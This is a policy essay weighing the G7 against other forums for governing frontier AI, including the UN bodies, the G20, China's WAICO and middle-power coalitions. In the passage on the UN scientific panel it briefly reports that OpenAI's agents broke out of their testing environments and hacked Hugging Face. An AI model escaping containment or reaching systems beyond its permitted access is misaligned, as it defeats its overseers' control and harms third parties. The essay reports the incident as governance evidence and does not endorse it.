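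Other members are also making plans. On 22 October, two days after the ministers' online meeting, Japan's chief cabinet secretary asked for a review of the country's AI law and a stronger AI Safety Institute, according to the Japanese Prime Minister's Office. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had ordered the work on 1 October. The government is starting with adoption. It wants its plans for spreading AI through the economy and public services ready by the end of 2026, and intends to work out how to strengthen AI governance after the new year.

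## Is the G7 the right forum for frontier AI?

The G7 is well placed to handle some parts of governing frontier AI. Its members could agree on common tests, and on what counts as an incident, sooner than a larger group could, and most of the leading developers are based in G7 countries. But China is not a member, and the other six members can do little about American companies unless the US government agrees. No other forum had solved both problems by late 2026, although several have more members, more experts or stronger legal powers.

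### The case for a small club

Kirton, the G7's most committed advocate on this subject, argued in December 2025 that AI governance at the highest level depends on the group. He compared it with the G20, whose leaders had made 195 commitments at their Johannesburg summit the month before. Only five were on AI, and most of those five were unambitious and focused on Africa. But the American government stayed away from Johannesburg, so the G20's size may not have been the main obstacle.

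A better argument for the G7 is that a rule agreed by a few governments could cover much of the world's AI computing power. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. A rule that every G7 member enforced would therefore reach at least three quarters of that computing power, and only eight parties, counting the EU, would have to accept the text.

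Small groups can also move faster. G7 officials wrote the Hiroshima code in just over five months. The UN spent six months on consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, to prepare for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two days of talks in Geneva in July 2026. The talks will not resume until May 2027.

G7 members' legal systems are similar enough for them to rely on one another's work. In an essay for *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, Chan, Alden and Bjola propose that G7 governments accept each other's safety assessments of high-risk AI agents before deployment. If the British AI Security Institute had tested an agent that defends power grids, for example, Canada would not have to repeat the test. The three also want a shared system for reporting incidents with agents in critical sectors, which could become a joint early warning system.

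Both ideas would save time and give smaller members access to tests they could not run themselves. But a developer could seek out the most lenient tester, so members would first need a minimum standard for testers. Members' laws also differ, despite talk of shared traditions. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models, while the American federal government relies mostly on developers voluntarily giving it access to new models.

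Finally, leaders can settle disputes that officials cannot, such as whether a trade ministry or a security agency should decide on exports of a model. But a meeting helps only if the participants want an agreement. At Evian, the leaders met with the developers and still adopted no text on access to models.

### The case against

#### China is outside

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House commentary, Krasodomski (2026) argues that global guardrails against loss of control need both the United States and China. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading American ones. One of them, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that led to the June order against Anthropic.

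The G7 members could agree to release any model that can hack power stations only to vetted defenders for its first six months. If a Chinese company then published the weights of an equally capable model, the defenders would have had a head start of six months at most. That would help against cyberattacks, because power companies could use the time to repair their software. It would help much less against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software repair. A delay may not help at all against loss of control, unless researchers use it to find better ways of controlling the models.

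Defenders of the G7 can reply that the US and China can deal with each other directly. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They reached this agreement without the G7, possibly more easily because no allies were involved.

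A channel between the American and Chinese governments can carry a warning, but the other six G7 members would hear of it only if the United States passed it on. An agreement to share alerts within the G7 would make the channel more useful to them, though it still would not give them any influence over what Chinese developers release.

#### Most of the world attends as a guest

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this objection in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has also warned against AI becoming "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites", according to the Chinese patent office's news item *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*. China gains from this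 criticism, but it is also fair. India has more people than all the G7 countries combined, yet it attended the Evian summit as an invited guest.

*Évian 2026* (2026), a paper from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, describes the G7's answer as "flexible geometry", in which the membership stays small but the host invites other countries to work on particular subjects. The five guest countries at Évian, for example, also took part in the preparations. The paper accepts that this leaves serious questions about legitimacy and representation. A guest can influence a text but cannot block it, and the next host does not have to invite the same countries.

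A wider membership would also change the agenda. In the consultations before the Geneva talks, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A small forum can therefore concentrate on frontier risks more easily, but poorer governments have less reason to adopt its rules if it ignores what they need most.

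#### One member has nearly all the developers

American companies make nearly all the most capable models, so the G7's members do not negotiate as equals. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the June order against Anthropic showed how far Washington controls other countries' access to frontier AI.

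This concentration makes rules easier to enforce only while Washington wants them, because one government could then apply them to a handful of companies. The Carnegie paper advises allied countries to find positions in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the EU some leverage.

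Europe's leverage as a supplier of chip machines is better at deterring a long ban than a sudden one. If Europe stopped supplying the machines, the models already in use would keep running, perhaps for years, whereas the American order of June took effect the same evening.

#### No inspectors, and a new agenda every year

The G7 has nobody to check whether a developer's answers are true. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the T7, the network of think tanks that advises the group, recommends adding common risk indicators and peer review to the Hiroshima process. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* proposes a council of governments, companies and others that would review companies' reports, publish best practices from them and suggest improvements to the code.

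Either proposal could give the G7 more oversight without a large staff of its own. Peer review costs little because governments lend their experts, as they do for the Financial Action Task Force. But neither proposal includes inspection. A council can notice that a report leaves out an answer, but only national authorities could ask to see the tests behind the answers. The G7's role would therefore be to check whether each member has an authority with the necessary powers and uses them.

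The annual change of host is another weakness. Shamir and Khullar warned in 2025 that allies were missing chances to work together on AI safety as they turned to national plans for innovation and adoption. The best counterevidence is the Hiroshima process, which has outlasted three changes of presidency with the OECD's help. However, the leaders' attention to the process faded, and they did not mention it at Evian.

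### What the other forums can do

The alternatives differ most in whether they include China and whether they can bind anyone.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all world regions | Assesses evidence | A first report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | One session |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, including the United States and China | Can bind all UN members, subject to five vetoes | A briefing on frontier AI |
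| AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi | Varies by host; the United States and China have both attended | None | Declarations, companies' safety pledges, a scientific report |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | National AI institutes and similar bodies, without China | None over developers | Joint testing exercises |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to countries outside Europe | Binds countries that ratify it | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
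| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Principles and a few commitments |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, led by China | Not yet clear | A founding agreement |
| Middle-power coalitions | Vary by subject | Whatever each member does at home | Partnerships and joint statements |

In theory, the Security Council is the strongest of these forums. France chaired a meeting there on 23 September 2026, the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls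 for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. The French foreign minister called for common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, and Russia's representative said each country should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and Russia can both veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules soon. France and the United States would also have the same dispute at any G7 meeting.

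The UN panel is more promising because it does not need governments to agree on policy. Its co-chairs declined to make recommendations, saying this would politicise its evidence. In September the panel described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The G7 could use such accounts to decide which incidents developers should have to report.

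The G20 has the better membership for an agreement on loss of control, since it includes China and India as well as the whole G7. The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Krasodomski wants it to use the position to pursue such an agreement. But the G20 also works by consensus, and it has done little on AI.

The AI summits have brought American and Chinese officials together since 2023, but each host chooses a new theme, so they have the same problem with continuity as the G7. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty. Its signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU, but it does not limit the capabilities of frontier models, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The network of AI institutes does the technical work that the G7 lacks.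 It can develop a common test, but governments would have to require developers to use it.

### China's organisation

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, chose the last day of the Evian summit to invite all countries to join a new AI organisation. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) contrasted the invitation with the G7's talk of access for "trusted partners". A month later, on 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

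The agreement's aims, that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", are broad enough for almost any government to accept. Some members want something more concrete. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office.

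Experts at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and said it was more about optics than clear commitments. They also pointed out that China has done more to help other countries through open models than through diplomacy. Countries can download these models whether or not they belong to WAICO.

WAICO has so far produced little on frontier safety that is comparable even to the Hiroshima code. But it offers its members a seat, which the G7 does not offer them. If the G7 wants those countries to adopt its tests, it will probably have to give them a part in writing the tests or help them run them.

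### Middle-power coalitions

Mark Carney has called for "building coalitions that work", issue by issue, among countries with enough in common to act together. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes the line to argue for "plurilateral" networks, which are groups of three or more willing countries. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that countries should combine complementary strengths and stop seeking complete independence in AI.

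Britain has begun to build such links. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work on technical standards, according to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A month later Britain agreed a statement of intent with Norway covering AI security and international governance. These arrangements suit testing because two institutes can start work without waiting for 20 governments. But the institutes can test an unreleased American model only if its developer gives them access.

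A more ambitious plan would have middle powers build their own advanced models. In November 2025, Bengio and researchers from Europe and Canada proposed that mid-sized economies pool computing power, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Such a project would reduce the damage from another American ban. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) supports the general idea, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve real choices.

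Whether the expense is worthwhile depends partly on the "frontier premium", Carnegie's term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap stays small, a country that loses access to an American model can switch to another at modest cost. If it grows quickly, the coalition would need enormous computing power to keep up, and the United States would have the most reason to restrict access. Rachman's doubts are most persuasive in that case.

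### The G7 as a first mover

In one design for the G7's future role, the members would write rules for themselves and let other countries join later, as they did with missile exports and money laundering. They would agree on a test for dangerous cyber abilities in AI models and a definition of an incident, then put both into national law or government contracts. A Chinese company that wanted to sell its model to German hospitals would have to pass the same test as an American one. Once enough companies had passed it, other governments might adopt the test because their own developers already used it.

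*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a way to develop AI standards on several tracks. The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea) would work together on one track. A track with China and a globally inclusive one could run at the same time, and the institutes would keep the results consistent. This seems wiser than bringing China in after the G7 has finished, because China is more likely to accept a standard that it helped to write.

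Washington would have to apply the rules to American developers first and keep them after a change of president. Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), argues that the G7 should accept the companies' proposal for common standards, but make the standards enforceable and let governments and civil society help write them. The Trump administration has shown little interest in that. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* notes that the administration also lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies among its policies. The administration might therefore object to the later stage in which China joins.

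At first, Beijing would have to let Chinese companies submit their models to foreign tests, but it would not have to sign anything. Eventually it would have to require similar tests at home. The approach is weakest for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may have nothing to lose by failing a test, unlike one that sells to German hospitals. The G7 could forbid banks and hospitals to use an untested model, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading it.

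### The G7 as a bloc that controls access

In the other design, only countries that met common standards would get the best models and chips. This would give governments a strong reason to adopt the standards, and it is close to the coalition that Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed at Evian. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, already has 24 signatories, though many joined without a guarantee of access to American models and have been seeking reassurance.

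Such a bloc would require the United States to limit its power to cut off allies' access to models. If Washington could still withdraw a model overnight after Germany had passed every test, German companies would be unwise to depend on the arrangement. The members would need to agree on the reasons for suspending access, a period of notice except in emergencies, and a way for allies to appeal. American presidents have rarely accepted such limits on export controls, and the June order suggests this one would be particularly reluctant.

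The bloc would not need China's consent, but it would work only if Chinese models stayed well behind or were hard to obtain. Otherwise an excluded country could use them instead. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. G7 industries still depend on Chinese minerals.

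The two designs conflict if the G7 applies them to the same things. China has little reason to adopt safety rules from a group whose purpose is to keep it behind, and poorer countries would see the tests as a barrier. The members could reduce the conflict by restricting only a few dangerous abilities, such as the unfiltered cyber skills of Mythos 5, to vetted users. They could then publish the tests and incident definitions for any country to use. Even then, the United States would have to agree to a common list of restrictions, and Chinese developers would have to leave the same abilities out of the weights they publish.
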